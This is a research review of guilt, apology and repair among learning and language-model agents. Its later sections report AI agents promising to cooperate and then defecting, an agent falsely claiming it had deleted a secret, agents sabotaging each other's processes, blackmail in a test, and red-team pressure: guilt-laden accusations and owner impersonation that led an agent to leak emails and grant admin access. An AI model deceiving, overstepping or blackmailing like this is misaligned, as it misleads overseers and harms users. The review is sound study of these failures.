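Even in such a mild dilemma, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, found that learners cooperated only about 47% of the time without punishment. Their agents were on a lattice and could see how many of their four neighbours cooperated. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 and found the most cooperation at about three. With one neighbour, agents cooperated only when exploring at random. With many neighbours, they kept switching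 between the two actions without settling on a stable policy.

On scale-free networks, Q-learners with about four links cooperated most and hubs almost never cooperated. Under imitation the pattern is reversed, with hubs cooperating and other agents copying them. Private guilt's success on these networks seemed to depend on that copying, so it probably would not carry over to Q-learners.

Agents that know only their own last move and payoff cooperate less, but *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) found that cooperation never quite died out as the temptation to defect rose. The paper contrasts this with imitation, under which cooperators quickly go extinct. However, its payoffs make it easier for cooperation to survive. With P = S = 0, an agent surrounded by defectors loses nothing by cooperating,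 whereas in the donation game it would lose c to each of them.

Material punishment can reduce cooperation. In the 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, cooperators punished neighbouring defectors 20% of the time. When punishers gave up little of their own payoff, cooperation rose steadily with the size of the fine. When they gave up 0.4 per defector, cooperation stayed near zero until the fine reached about 0.63, and then jumped to a high level. Below that point, agents cooperated less than they did with no punishment. They learned to avoid cooperating because only cooperators had to give up payoff to punish.

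Two studies from 2026 come closer to felt guilt, because they change only the reward that agents learn from. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed each agent's payoff with its reputation, which rises by one point out of 100 when it cooperates and falls by one when it defects. Defecting thus lowers the agent's later rewards without affecting its payoff, much as a lasting bad conscience would. Agents cooperated more when reputation had more weight. The effect vanished when they learned extremely slowly, or when they valued the distant future almost as much as the present.

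In *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent gives more weight to its neighbours' average payoff and less to its own when those neighbours have good reputations. Like social guilt, this makes the agent considerate mainly towards agents that have cooperated. All the agents could end up cooperating at temptations up to about t = 0.42, where the benefit is 3.4 times the cost. At slightly higher temptations, cooperation collapsed.

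The reward formula suggests why the change is so abrupt. Leaving later rounds aside, cooperating increases an agent's reward when its neighbours' average reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above

4t / (1 + 5t).

At t = 0.42 this is 0.54. Reputations start at an average of 0.5, so small early differences can decide whether reputations and cooperation rise or fall together. At t = 0.47, some runs reached about 80% cooperation while others ended in almost universal defection.

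In both studies, the designers wrote the social term and fixed how it works. There appears to be no published study in which Q-learners on a lattice acquire or lose guilt itself.

The payoffs suggest that at t = 0.1, a felt private penalty above 0.1 would make cooperation the better choice in every round, and nearly all the agents would cooperate. An agent that then lost its penalty would earn 1.10 a round instead of 1.00, while each of its four neighbours would fall to about 0.73. If agents adjusted their own penalties to raise their material payoff, each would gain by dropping its guilt as long as its neighbours kept cooperating. With private guilt, the neighbours would keep cooperating because their own penalties would still make defection the worse choice. With social guilt, they could stop cooperating, but an agent on these lattices chooses one action for all four neighbours, so it could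 stop cooperating with the defector only by doing the same to the other three.

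## Do language-model agents cooperate after they apologise?

A Q-learner learns from its rewards which actions to avoid, whereas a language model has already learned from human writing how people apologise, and it can apologise without then changing its behaviour. The evolutionary models build apology and reform into a single strategy, but Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues measured the two separately in *From Apology to Action* (2026). Their team includes Han, who also worked on the guilt and apology models.

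### An offence the agents did not choose

The study used Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model played only against a copy of itself. The experimenters told both agents what each had supposedly just done and how many penalty points each had received, rather than having them play the round that led to the apology. This follows the method of *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), which also gave models a previous outcome and asked for the next move.

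Each agent then decided whether to apologise, without knowing what the other would do. An apology could contain up to 30 words. Agents also chose a reason for their decision from a fixed list that included remorse, repairing trust and future benefit. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both agents chose one last time whether to cooperate or defect.

The experiment used three penalty tables, in which lower numbers are better:

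| | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 2 each | 5 each |
| Only one defects | 0 for the defector, 10 for the cooperator | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Both defect | 6 each | 8 each | 8 each |

The mild table is a donation game with c = 2 and b = 8, so its benefit-to-cost ratio is 4, as in the easier of the two network settings. In the harsh table, defecting on a cooperator gains an agent 5 points, compared with 2 in the mild table. It is also an unusual prisoner's dilemma, because two agents that took turns exploiting each other would average 5 points a round, the same as two steady cooperators.

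The experimenters ran 8,640 two-agent trials, ten for every combination of conditions. In 480 trials, the agents knew only the outcome of the latest round. In another 7,680, the experimenters also told them the outcome of the round before it and which agents had apologised in that earlier round. In the final 480, the agents did not receive this history, but an agent that apologised could compensate its partner.

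### When each model apologises

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, whether or not their partner had also defected, and rarely apologised after cooperating. In the trials with history, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often after exploiting its partner than after being exploited, and Gemini 97 points more often.

Claude's gap was only 14 points with history and 37 points without it. Whether Claude apologised depended heavily on the earlier apologies. After exploiting its partner, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the round before, but only 23% of the time if Claude alone had. After mutual defection, the figures were 98% and 42%. Claude had apologised in the earlier round in both cases, so the difference is whether its partner had too.

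Claude sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation too. In the trials with penalty-free apologies, this happened only under the harsh table, where each player gets 5 penalty points even when both cooperate. Claude may have treated those points as a sign that something had gone wrong.

Mistral was no more likely to apologise when it was at fault. Without history, it apologised every time it exploited its partner and every time it was exploited. With history, it apologised 11 percentage points more often after being exploited than after exploiting its partner.

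### What the agents do next

The table shows how often agents cooperated after the apology stage when apologies were costless. It combines trials with and without history, but about 94% included history. A dash means either that too few trials lacked an apology for a useful comparison or that the paper's text gives no figure.

| Model and previous round | Agent, after apologising | Its partner | Agent, without apologising | Its partner |
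|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, had exploited its partner | 0.96 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Gemini, had exploited its partner | 0.99 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Claude, had exploited its partner | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Mistral, had exploited its partner | 0.48 | 0.21 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5, both had defected | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Gemini, both had defected | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Claude, both had defected | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
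| Mistral, both had defected | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for defecting. The partners they had wronged cooperated much less reliably, and more than half of Gemini's partners defected. Those partners were also copies of Gemini, so they defected after an apology that Gemini almost always honours. This does not necessarily show distrust, because an agent might expect the apologiser to cooperate and still retaliate once.

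After exploiting its partner, a Claude agent was much more likely to cooperate if it had apologised than if it had not. But Claude also apologised more when both sides had apologised before, and that friendlier history may itself have encouraged cooperation. Agents that apologised also cooperated more often in the trials without history, so history cannot be the whole explanation.

After Claude had been exploited, the relationship reversed. Claude cooperated in 48% of trials when it apologised and 68% when it did not.

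Mistral's apologies were a poor guide to whether it would cooperate. In all 30 trials without history in which one agent had exploited the other, counted from the victim's side, both agents apologised and then defected. Of the 480 such trials with history, 103 ended in mutual cooperation, and almost all of those were among the 120 in which the agents had supposedly cooperated in the round before. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated far more often when it had not apologised.

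We can't tell whether the apology stage itself changed behaviour, because the study by Ufeoshi and colleagues had no control group that skipped it. Pal and colleagues tested older models without apologies, which gives a rough baseline. After exploiting a partner, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in all 50 trials and Llama 3.3 in 49, but GPT-5 cooperated in only 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also never cooperated after being exploited. Apologising could explain the much higher figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the newer models may simply play differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a 2026 comparison, found that cooperation varied across providers and model generations. Pal and colleagues also used neutral labels, while Ufeoshi and colleagues named the prisoner's dilemma in their prompt.

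### Apologies that recommend defection

The agents' stated reasons did not help much in predicting whether mutual cooperation followed. When agents had exploited a partner and gave repairing trust as their reason, mutual cooperation followed in about 74% of Claude's trials but only about 23% of Mistral's.

Agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. In one trial, Claude proposed that both agents choose Option B, the cooperative option, but then defected while its partner cooperated. Claude also sometimes confused the two options, suggesting that both agents "cooperate" on Option A to reduce their penalties, although A meant defection and would have increased them.

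Mistral made the same mistake consistently in the compensation experiment. After being exploited, it apologised in all 30 trials, recommended that both agents choose Option A, and chose A itself every time. Its partner picked B in 21 trials and so was exploited in turn. A partner that ignored the friendly wording and looked only at the recommended letter would have predicted Mistral's choice correctly every time.

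This makes it hard to call such apologies fake. The pretenders in the evolutionary models defect because defection earns more, whereas these agents may have confused the labels. Rerunning the trials with the labels swapped would help show whether the agents confused the labels or defected for the higher payoff.

The labels may matter in related work too. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, let four small models exchange one-sentence messages before each round of a ten-round game. Across four games, messages reduced how often agents switched actions between rounds from 64% to 19% and increased their earnings. Messages also made agents choose A more often, but here A was the cooperative option in the prisoner's dilemma. If discussion draws models towards the option named first, it would produce more cooperation in this study and more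 defection in the other.

### Does payment predict cooperation better than words?

In the compensation experiment, an apologising agent could offer repair by taking on some of its partner's penalty points. No model paid anything after it had cooperated. After exploiting a partner, every model apologised in all 30 trials, but they differed in how often they paid:

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment | Both cooperated after words alone |
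|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | only one trial |
| Gemini | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | no trials |

Gemini provides the most useful comparison. It cooperated in all 30 trials, whether or not it had paid, so payment did not predict its next move. But its partner cooperated in all eight trials with a payment and in only four of the 22 without one. If payment and the partner's cooperation were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 sets of trials. In one unpaid trial, the partner defected after Gemini promised to cooperate but wrote that it could not take on extra penalty points, although it had none at the time.

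Claude, by contrast, cooperated less often when it had paid, in five of 14 trials, than when it had not, in at least nine of 16. There are too few trials to rule out chance, and the penalty table may partly explain the difference, because Claude cooperated much less after apologising under the harsh table.

GPT-5.5 and Mistral paid so regularly that their trials show little about what difference a payment makes. Mistral offenders cooperated in 39 of 60 trials, counting those with either the first or the second agent as the offender, while the agents they had exploited cooperated in only one of 60. In the 30 earlier trials without the option to pay, no Mistral offender cooperated. The option may have made offenders more cooperative, but the team had also switched to a different service for running Mistral, with a different temperature setting (which controls how random a model's choices are).

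The average payments were large enough to deter defection under the conventional and mild tables, but too small to compensate the victim fully. To make exploitation unprofitable, an agent has to pay more than it saved by defecting, which is 2 points under those two tables and 5 under the harsh one. Full compensation would be 8 points under the conventional and mild tables and 5 under the harsh one. Gemini's average payment of 5 points splits the 10 penalty points equally, which under the harsh table gives both agents exactly what they would have had from cooperating.

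However, the agents did not lose anything, because the adjusted penalties that the experimenters showed them did not count towards any final score. Theories of costly apology rely on repeated losses that reduce a pretender's payoff, so an agent that gives up notional points once and then defects does not contradict these theories.

### How far the models match the theory's strategies

GPT-5.5 and Gemini match contrite tit for tat more closely than they match the reforming agents of the guilt models, although they also move from defection to apology to cooperation. Under contrite tit for tat, two players who both defect from good standing are both in the wrong, so both then cooperate, as these models did. After a one-sided defection, the offender cooperates while the victim retaliates once, but Gemini's victims retaliated only about half the time and GPT-5.5's about a third of the time. If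 the apologies had any effect here, they spared some offenders that retaliation.

The reforming agent in the guilt models also chooses to defect in the first round, whereas the language-model agents here were only told that they had defected. When Pal and colleagues asked five earlier models for an opening move, four always cooperated and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41 of 50 trials. If such agents choose their own moves, they may seldom commit the defection for which they apologised here, just as a contrite player wrongly defects only by mistake.

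GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for nearly every defection, as an agent with private guilt would, but paid only partners that had cooperated, which is closer to social guilt. Claude also paid only partners that had cooperated. Its verbal apologies resembled social guilt too, because it apologised more to partners that had apologised before. The resemblance is imperfect because social guilt requires only that the partner cooperate, and Claude withheld most apologies from cooperative partners that had not joined in its earlier apology.

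Mistral is harder to classify. With costless apologies and no history, its repair was only verbal. When it could pay, it behaved much like an unreformed payer after mutual defection. It paid in all 30 trials, 2 points on average, and both agents then defected in 21 of them. Since the two agents were in the same position, their payments presumably roughly cancelled out. This resembles the trap in the earlier calculation for repair. However, Mistral did not always defect, as an unreformed payer does. It also apologised for having been exploited, which no strategy in those models does.

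### What changes when the partner is a different model

Two copies of the same model probably interpret an apology the same way. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with announcements. Over ten rounds, groups of five agents privately planned a move, announced one publicly and then acted. The agents were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and they played six games. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as mere talk. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An apology that one model always honours might therefore mean little to another.

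Even the same model kept its promises more often in some games than in others. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 97% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15% of the time in one where everybody's reward depended on the lowest effort by any player. In the restaurant game, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which benefited the group. Their announcements, like Mistral's apologies, were misleading but did not hide selfish behaviour.

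Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for instances of their own model family than for others. It is unclear whether this preference affected the apology trials, because the prompt that Ufeoshi and colleagues quote refers to the other agent only as "your opponent".

The trials also stopped after one move, so they could not show whether an agent that cooperated would defect in the next round, or whether a partner that retaliated would forgive the agent a round later. More successful agents had no way to spread, so the study does not test whether any of these habits would persist in a population.

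### Repair over several rounds

Longer interactions provide some evidence about what happens after that first move. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini agents repeatedly chose how much to produce for a shared market, where higher total output lowers everyone's price. Two agents settled on the cooperative amount of 3.75 units each. The experimenters then made one of them overproduce at 5.625 units, and the other retaliated by producing 5. Next they made the offender cut its output to 2.5, and its partner returned to 3.75.

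Yao and colleagues call the cut an apology, although the agents exchanged no messages. It is a form of repair in which the offender, at 2.5 units, earns 21.9 instead of the cooperative 28.1, and its partner, at 3.75 units, earns 32.8. This was a single demonstration, and both the offence and the amends were scripted. An example of the team's prompts for cooperative play, from a different game, told agents to match cooperation and punish exploitation. Similar instructions may partly explain the quick forgiveness.

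Older models could be much less forgiving. According to Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 defected permanently after a single bad round in the experiments in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025).

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how quickly agents regain trust in a partner that has let them down but neither apologises nor pays. Three copies of a model and one scripted teammate played a series of games in which each held part of a password. Checking somebody's part cost a coin, and submitting a wrong password was fatal, so fewer checks indicated more trust. The average number of checks per game was:

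| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always reliable | Teammate failed once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

After a teammate failed once early on, ten games of good conduct partly restored Claude's and GPT-5.1's trust, but Gemini kept checking about as often as it did with no memory. Gemini is also the model whose wronged agents mostly rejected apologies that came without a payment. Two failures in a row did more lasting damage to trust than two spread far apart. Claude Opus aimed 53% of its checks at the teammate that had failed when the failures were consecutive, compared with 37% when they were far apart. The failures were wrong answers, though, and a model may judge incompetence differently from exploitation.

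Language-model agents can also bargain over apologies. In a simulated buyer-seller dispute in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), one agent offered a partial refund if the other apologised, and the other refused. An apology made in exchange for money is weak evidence of what the agent will do later.

Agents working on a real task have both apologised and repaired harm. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several agents incompatible instructions for rewriting the same software, without telling them about one another. The agents began killing each other's processes and locking each other out of accounts. Some later wrote apologies in shared files, removed their malicious code, agreed a truce and asked for a human to step in. Removing the code mattered more than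 apologising, because it ended the harm whether or not the apologies affected the other agents. Machine gives no figures for how often this happened or how long the truces lasted.

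## How can a guilt-prone agent be exploited?

Some language models' misplaced apologies can mislead a partner by accident, but a partner can also exploit a guilt-prone agent on purpose. The partner can feel no guilt itself, accept a penalty for each offence and keep offending, show guilt without accepting a penalty, or falsely accuse the agent of causing harm.

The table compares these partners with an honest one over a ten-round game with b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 1.1. Both agents defect in the first round. In the last row, γ goes to the partner. Both agents cooperate in the nine later rounds, but the partner claims to have been harmed in each one.

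| Partner | Guilt it exploits | Guilt-prone agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest social-guilt agent | – | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Never feels guilt | Private | −10.1 | 18.0 |
| Pays and reoffends | Social | −10.1 | 7.0 |
| Shows guilt without paying | Social | −10.1 | 18.0 |
| Makes false accusations | Private or social | −0.9 | 18.9 |

The agent ends with the same total against three of the partners, because in each case it loses γ once and then helps for nine rounds without getting help in return.

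### Partners that never feel guilt

An unconditional defector earns 18 points from a private-guilt agent. The defence is social guilt, which adds the monitoring cost γs.

If monitoring is reliable, it prevents large losses in exchange for small ones. At γs = 0.1, a social-guilt agent loses 1 point to a defector over ten rounds instead of 10.1, and it loses an extra 0.1 with an honest partner. Monitoring therefore raises the agent's average score once more than about 1.1% of partners are defectors. At γs = 0.5, the threshold is about 9%. An agent that rarely meets defectors does better without monitoring, which is why private guilt displaced social guilt in the model with monitoring costs.

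### How people treat cooperative machines

Some of an artificial agent's partners will be people, who may feel less guilt about exploiting a machine than about exploiting each other. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, Jurgis Karpus and others, 2021) reported nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with either a person or an AI agent. LMU's press release, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, puts the number of participants at nearly 2,000. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but exploited it more, so distrust can't explain the difference.

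If people cooperated 15 percentage points less often with an agent that always cooperates than with one another, the agent would lose 0.3 points a round at b = 2, almost a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

Participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, but participants in Japan cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. Conversation may also matter. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 and chatted with it, either before every round or only before the first round of each game. Cooperation with the AI was high, but the human comparison group came from an earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with a person or the AI.

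Making an AI agent kinder doesn't seem to be enough to get people to cooperate with it as much as they do with one another. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) gave AI agents a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona in an experiment with 1,152 people. Only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as people draw from one another, even though they sometimes broke promises they had made before the game. This fits the theoretical case for social guilt over private guilt, although the experiment did not test guilt.

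There is also good evidence that people will punish machines for unfairness. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants in which people gave up their own money to punish unfair algorithms as often as unfair humans. The original paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026), found that punishing an algorithm did not consistently restore a sense of justice, whereas punishing a person did.

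These results are compatible with the evidence of exploitation because the machines behaved differently. In the punishment experiments they had treated people unfairly, whereas in the exploitation experiments they were cooperative. If both findings hold, machines get less credit than people for cooperating but just as much blame for being unfair. That would be bad for the reforming agents of the 2017 model, which start every game by defecting. A human partner might pay to punish that first move, in addition to the agent's self-punishment.

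### When the agent cooperates and its owner defects

People can also exploit agents that they control. Christoph Adami of Michigan State University led a modelling study of this, which The Brighter Side's *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* describes. Simulated human players evolved over 10,000 generations in a public goods game, with AI agents replacing some of each player's neighbours. The team ran 100 simulations for each of three policies:

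- When the AI agents always had to cooperate, total cooperation rose only in proportion to their number. The human players became no more cooperative.
- When players controlled how cooperative the nearby AI agents were, they evolved to make the agents cooperate while defecting themselves.
- When the agents copied the player's own tendency to cooperate, cooperation became worthwhile for the player under a wider range of conditions.

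In the earlier public goods game for five, every point contributed returns 0.6 to each member. A player that controls its four neighbours, all AI agents, gets 2.4 points if they all contribute and it keeps its own point, compared with 2.0 if it contributes too. The agents give up 4 points between them, but the model doesn't subtract those points from the player's payoff.

Copying changes this because the player's own choice now determines what the agents do. With m copying agents in a group of n, a player that contributes also brings in m further contributions, so contributing pays when

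r(1 + m)/n > 1,

where r is the multiplier. In the example one copying neighbour is enough. With four, the player gets 2 points if it contributes and nothing if it doesn't.

A guilt-prone agent working for a selfish owner could be misused in the same way. If the owner keeps the 2 points from exploiting somebody and the agent bears the guilt penalty of 1.1, the penalty doesn't deter the owner. The defence is to apply γ to whoever receives the gain, which requires somebody to trace the offence to the owner. Adami's remedy has a similar requirement, because the model assumes that agents observe and copy players perfectly. The model also leaves out networks, reciprocity and punishment, and the team cautions against applying the results directly to the real world.

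### Paying a fee to keep offending

Setting γ above c defends against an unreformed payer, but has the drawback of also helping unconditional cooperators. In the opening table, the payer earns 7.0 points, less than the 7.9 it would have earned by reforming.

The defence also discourages exploitation without protecting the victim when it happens. If a partner keeps exploiting the guilt-prone agent anyway, perhaps because its designer set its strategy badly, the agent still loses 10.1 points. Repair would reduce the harm. If the 1.1 points the partner gives up after each offence went to the victim, the victim would end the game with 0.9 points instead. With full compensation of 2 points, it would get 9, the same as from honest cooperation.

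A fixed penalty can also be exploited if some rounds matter more than others. Suppose that the stakes in one round are ten times the usual, so that b = 20 and c = 10. A partner that defects only in this round saves 10 points and loses 1.1 to the penalty, for a net gain of 8.9, while its victim loses 20. Since it then goes back to cooperating, it looks like an agent that slipped once and made up for it. To deter it, γ would have to rise with the gain from each offence, but that gain would have to be estimated, and the offender has an incentive to understate it.

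Another possibility is a cost that rises with each offence. The following figures come from the payoffs of the 2017 model, not from a published simulation. If the first offence costs 0.5 and every later one costs 1.5, one agent of each kind earns these amounts per round in a population of social-guilt agents:

| Agent | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Social-guilt agent | 0.85 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.80 |
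| Unreformed payer | 0.40 |
| Unconditional defector | 0 |

None of the other three strategies could invade while rare, because the light penalty for a first offence kept cooperators out and the heavier penalties for later offences kept payers out. Tolerating one offence had a similar effect in the well-mixed model.

However, a rising charge also makes honest agents lose more when they make mistakes. With a 5% chance of a slip in each of the nine later rounds, an honest agent would lose about 0.7 points a game to the higher charge. Partners also have to count one another's offences, which adds to the work of monitoring.

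### Showing guilt without paying

An agent that only pretends to feel guilt earns 18 points whatever the value of γ, because it never deducts γ from its own score. Raising γ only lowers the scores of the honest agents it imitates. The pretender's success depends on whether its partner can tell it from an honest agent.

Suppose that the pretender has to show guilt after every defection, that its partner believes each display with probability p, and that the first failure ends the cooperation. Over the ten rounds, the pretender can expect to earn

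2(p + p² + … + p⁹).

| Share of false displays believed | Pretender's expected total |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 |
| 80% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

An honest agent earns 7.9, so partners must detect about 17% of false displays before pretending stops being worthwhile. But a partner must be willing to end the relationship after one failed display, and it will sometimes mistake an honest display for a false one. If each agent rejected 5% of honest displays, at least one agent would reject the other in almost 10% of honest pairs. Losing nine rounds of cooperation that often would lower each honest agent's average score by nearly 0.9 points a game, almost as much as γ.

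Artificial agents can also give false reports of repair without intending to. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes an agent called Ash that agreed to delete an email containing a researcher's secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email setup and announced that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the online mailbox. Ash had lost access to its own email without helping the person who had asked for help. A partner that checked only whether Ash had given something up would have accepted this as repair.

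It is better to check the result, such as whether the email still exists or the payment has arrived. Repair is easier to check this way than self-punishment, because the victim can see what it has received but may not be able to see what the offender has lost. But checking takes time and access, and access to another agent's mailbox is itself a risk.

People may not check carefully whether a machine's show of guilt is genuine. Dolan reports that a machine's response to punishment, such as sounding hurt or promising fairer offers, can strengthen people's feeling that justice has been done. A designer can produce either response without the machine losing anything, so displays that could help an honest system regain trust would also help one that doesn't change its behavior.

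### Why false accusations work

In the guilt models, only an agent's own acts can raise its guilt level. A deployed agent may have to rely on what others tell it, and an accuser can then raise its guilt without any offence. How much the accuser gains depends on how the agent responds. These are the payoffs from one round in which both agents cooperated, except in the last row, where the accuser defects and calls it justified retaliation:

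| Response of the accused agent | Accused agent | Accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the accusation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Punishes itself | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Compensates the accuser | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Cooperates while the accuser defects | −1.0 | 2.0 |

A false accuser can spread by lowering others' scores, even though their self-punishment gives it no extra points. Agents in the evolutionary models tend to copy those who earn more, and the accuser finishes 1.1 points ahead of the agent it accused. If that were the average difference between them, the accused agent would copy the accuser 75% of the time at β = 1.

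An agent may have good reason to pay even when it is probably innocent. Suppose nine rounds remain, a real victim will stop cooperating unless the agent pays, and a liar will keep cooperating either way. Refusing a true claim loses 9 points and paying loses 1.1, so a single payment is worthwhile if the accusation is more than about 12% likely to be true. But if the agent pays every time, a liar can repeat the claim each round and take more than the agent gains from cooperating.

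### How researchers pressed an agent into concessions

Shapira and colleagues provide the closest real example. In February 2026, they ran language-model agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, files and other tools. Each agent had a virtual machine of its own, lasting memory and an email account, and could talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to find weaknesses.

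In one test, Ash, an agent running on the Kimi K2.5 model, had committed a real offence by publishing an account of its work that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected this and each later concession as inadequate. Ash removed names, addresses and research descriptions from its memory and daily logs. It then agreed to leave the server and told other users that it would no longer respond to them.

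Ash refused some demands. It showed what it had removed from its memory but would not reveal the full file. It first offered to delete that file, then decided that this was disproportionate and kept refusing to delete it, even when another agent argued for deletion. It also could not leave the server by itself, because only an administrator could remove it. After more than an hour, its owner told it that it could stay, and it immediately agreed.

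The accuser in this case exaggerated a real fault instead of inventing one. The guilt models exclude such exaggeration because γ is fixed in advance and one penalty settles one offence. Here the injured person decided how much was enough, and nothing Ash offered settled the matter. Shapira's team concludes that Ash confused making amends with obedience, and suggests that training models to respond helpfully to distress made Ash easier to exploit.

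Ash made things worse by inaccurately saying that its record of the researcher was gone. The names were still in the current conversation, which it could read. When a second researcher pointed out the inconsistency, the first could present it as another offence. An agent that describes its amends carelessly can therefore give its accuser a new complaint.

Another of the team's tests came closer to a false accusation. A researcher's email to Ash had arrived empty because of a technical error. The researcher rejected Ash's suggested fixes and blamed Ash for a breach of privacy, and Ash apologised. The researcher then claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash handed over 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the contents of nine other people's emails. The researcher had combined blame with urgency and a plausible technical purpose, so it's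 impossible to say how much the apology contributed.

An accuser can also make its accusation to other agents. After the attempt to delete the secret, Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on a public list of offenders for stealing and deleting a password without permission, although the researcher who had shared the password had asked Ash to delete it. Being open about a mistake should make an agent easier to trust, but here it gave another agent material for a false accusation.

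These are single cases, meant to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. The researchers did not repeat the tests without the appeals to guilt, so other kinds of pressure might have worked as well. The setup also went against OpenClaw's own security advice against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly. In a different test, agents recognised an attempt at manipulation and resisted it. Newer models may respond differently.

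### Defending against an accuser

One possible defence, based on the models, is to set the amends for an offence in advance and treat the matter as closed once the agent has made them, whether or not the accuser is satisfied. This would have stopped the escalation against Ash, probably at the offer to remove the name. The drawback is that a victim whose loss is greater than the set amends gets nothing further.

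Capping the number of times an agent gives compensation would limit how much a liar can gain from repeated false claims. If an agent compensates only one unconfirmed accusation per game, a liar gains at most 1.1 points. But at a 5% error rate, an agent makes at least two mistakes in about 9% of ten-round games, and some real victims would then go without compensation.

An agent could instead make amends only when its own records support the accusation. It would then ignore invented offences, but it would also reject true claims about harm it hadn't noticed, and two agents with conflicting records could start a feud. The records also need protection. When Ash deleted names from its memory and logs, it erased evidence that might have helped it judge later accusations.

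Referring disputes to the owner worked immediately for Ash, but only after the owner noticed. It also takes the owner's time and gives attackers a new target, the owner's identity. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher adopted the display name of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel. Ash had detected the same trick in a channel where it could compare user IDs, but in the new channel it accepted the false identity, deleted its memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. An arbitrator that both sides trust would have to solve this identity problem before it could settle any question of guilt.

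## What would let guilt-like rules last among deployed AI agents?

In the evolutionary models, agents copy others that earn more. Deployed AI agents change in other ways. Developers retrain them, customers switch between them, and agents pick up methods from one another while they work. A developer could therefore keep a rule that would die out in the models, and the next update could remove one that would win in them.

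### What selects among deployed agents

| What happens | What decides it | How many agents change at once |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in the models copies another | The difference between their payoffs | One |
| A developer retrains a model | Whatever the developer trains for | Every copy of the model |
| A customer switches to another model | The results the customer can see | All the agents that customer runs |
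| An agent copies what it sees in a shared record | What the record shows | One, often only for the current task |

A developer can keep a rule that lowers an agent's earnings or remove one that raises them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives an example unrelated to guilt. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in a test scenario that made it possible. Anthropic then changed its safety training and reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed in that test. The change didn't depend on blackmailing agents earning less than others. Like the felt penalties of learning agents, a guilt rule would last as long as the designer kept it.

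Customers come closer to following the imitation rule because they compare results. In a population of social-guilt agents at γ = 1.1, though, a social-guilt agent earns only 0.01 points less per round than an unconditional cooperator. Few customers would notice that difference, but they would probably notice an agent that pays compensation out of their own account.

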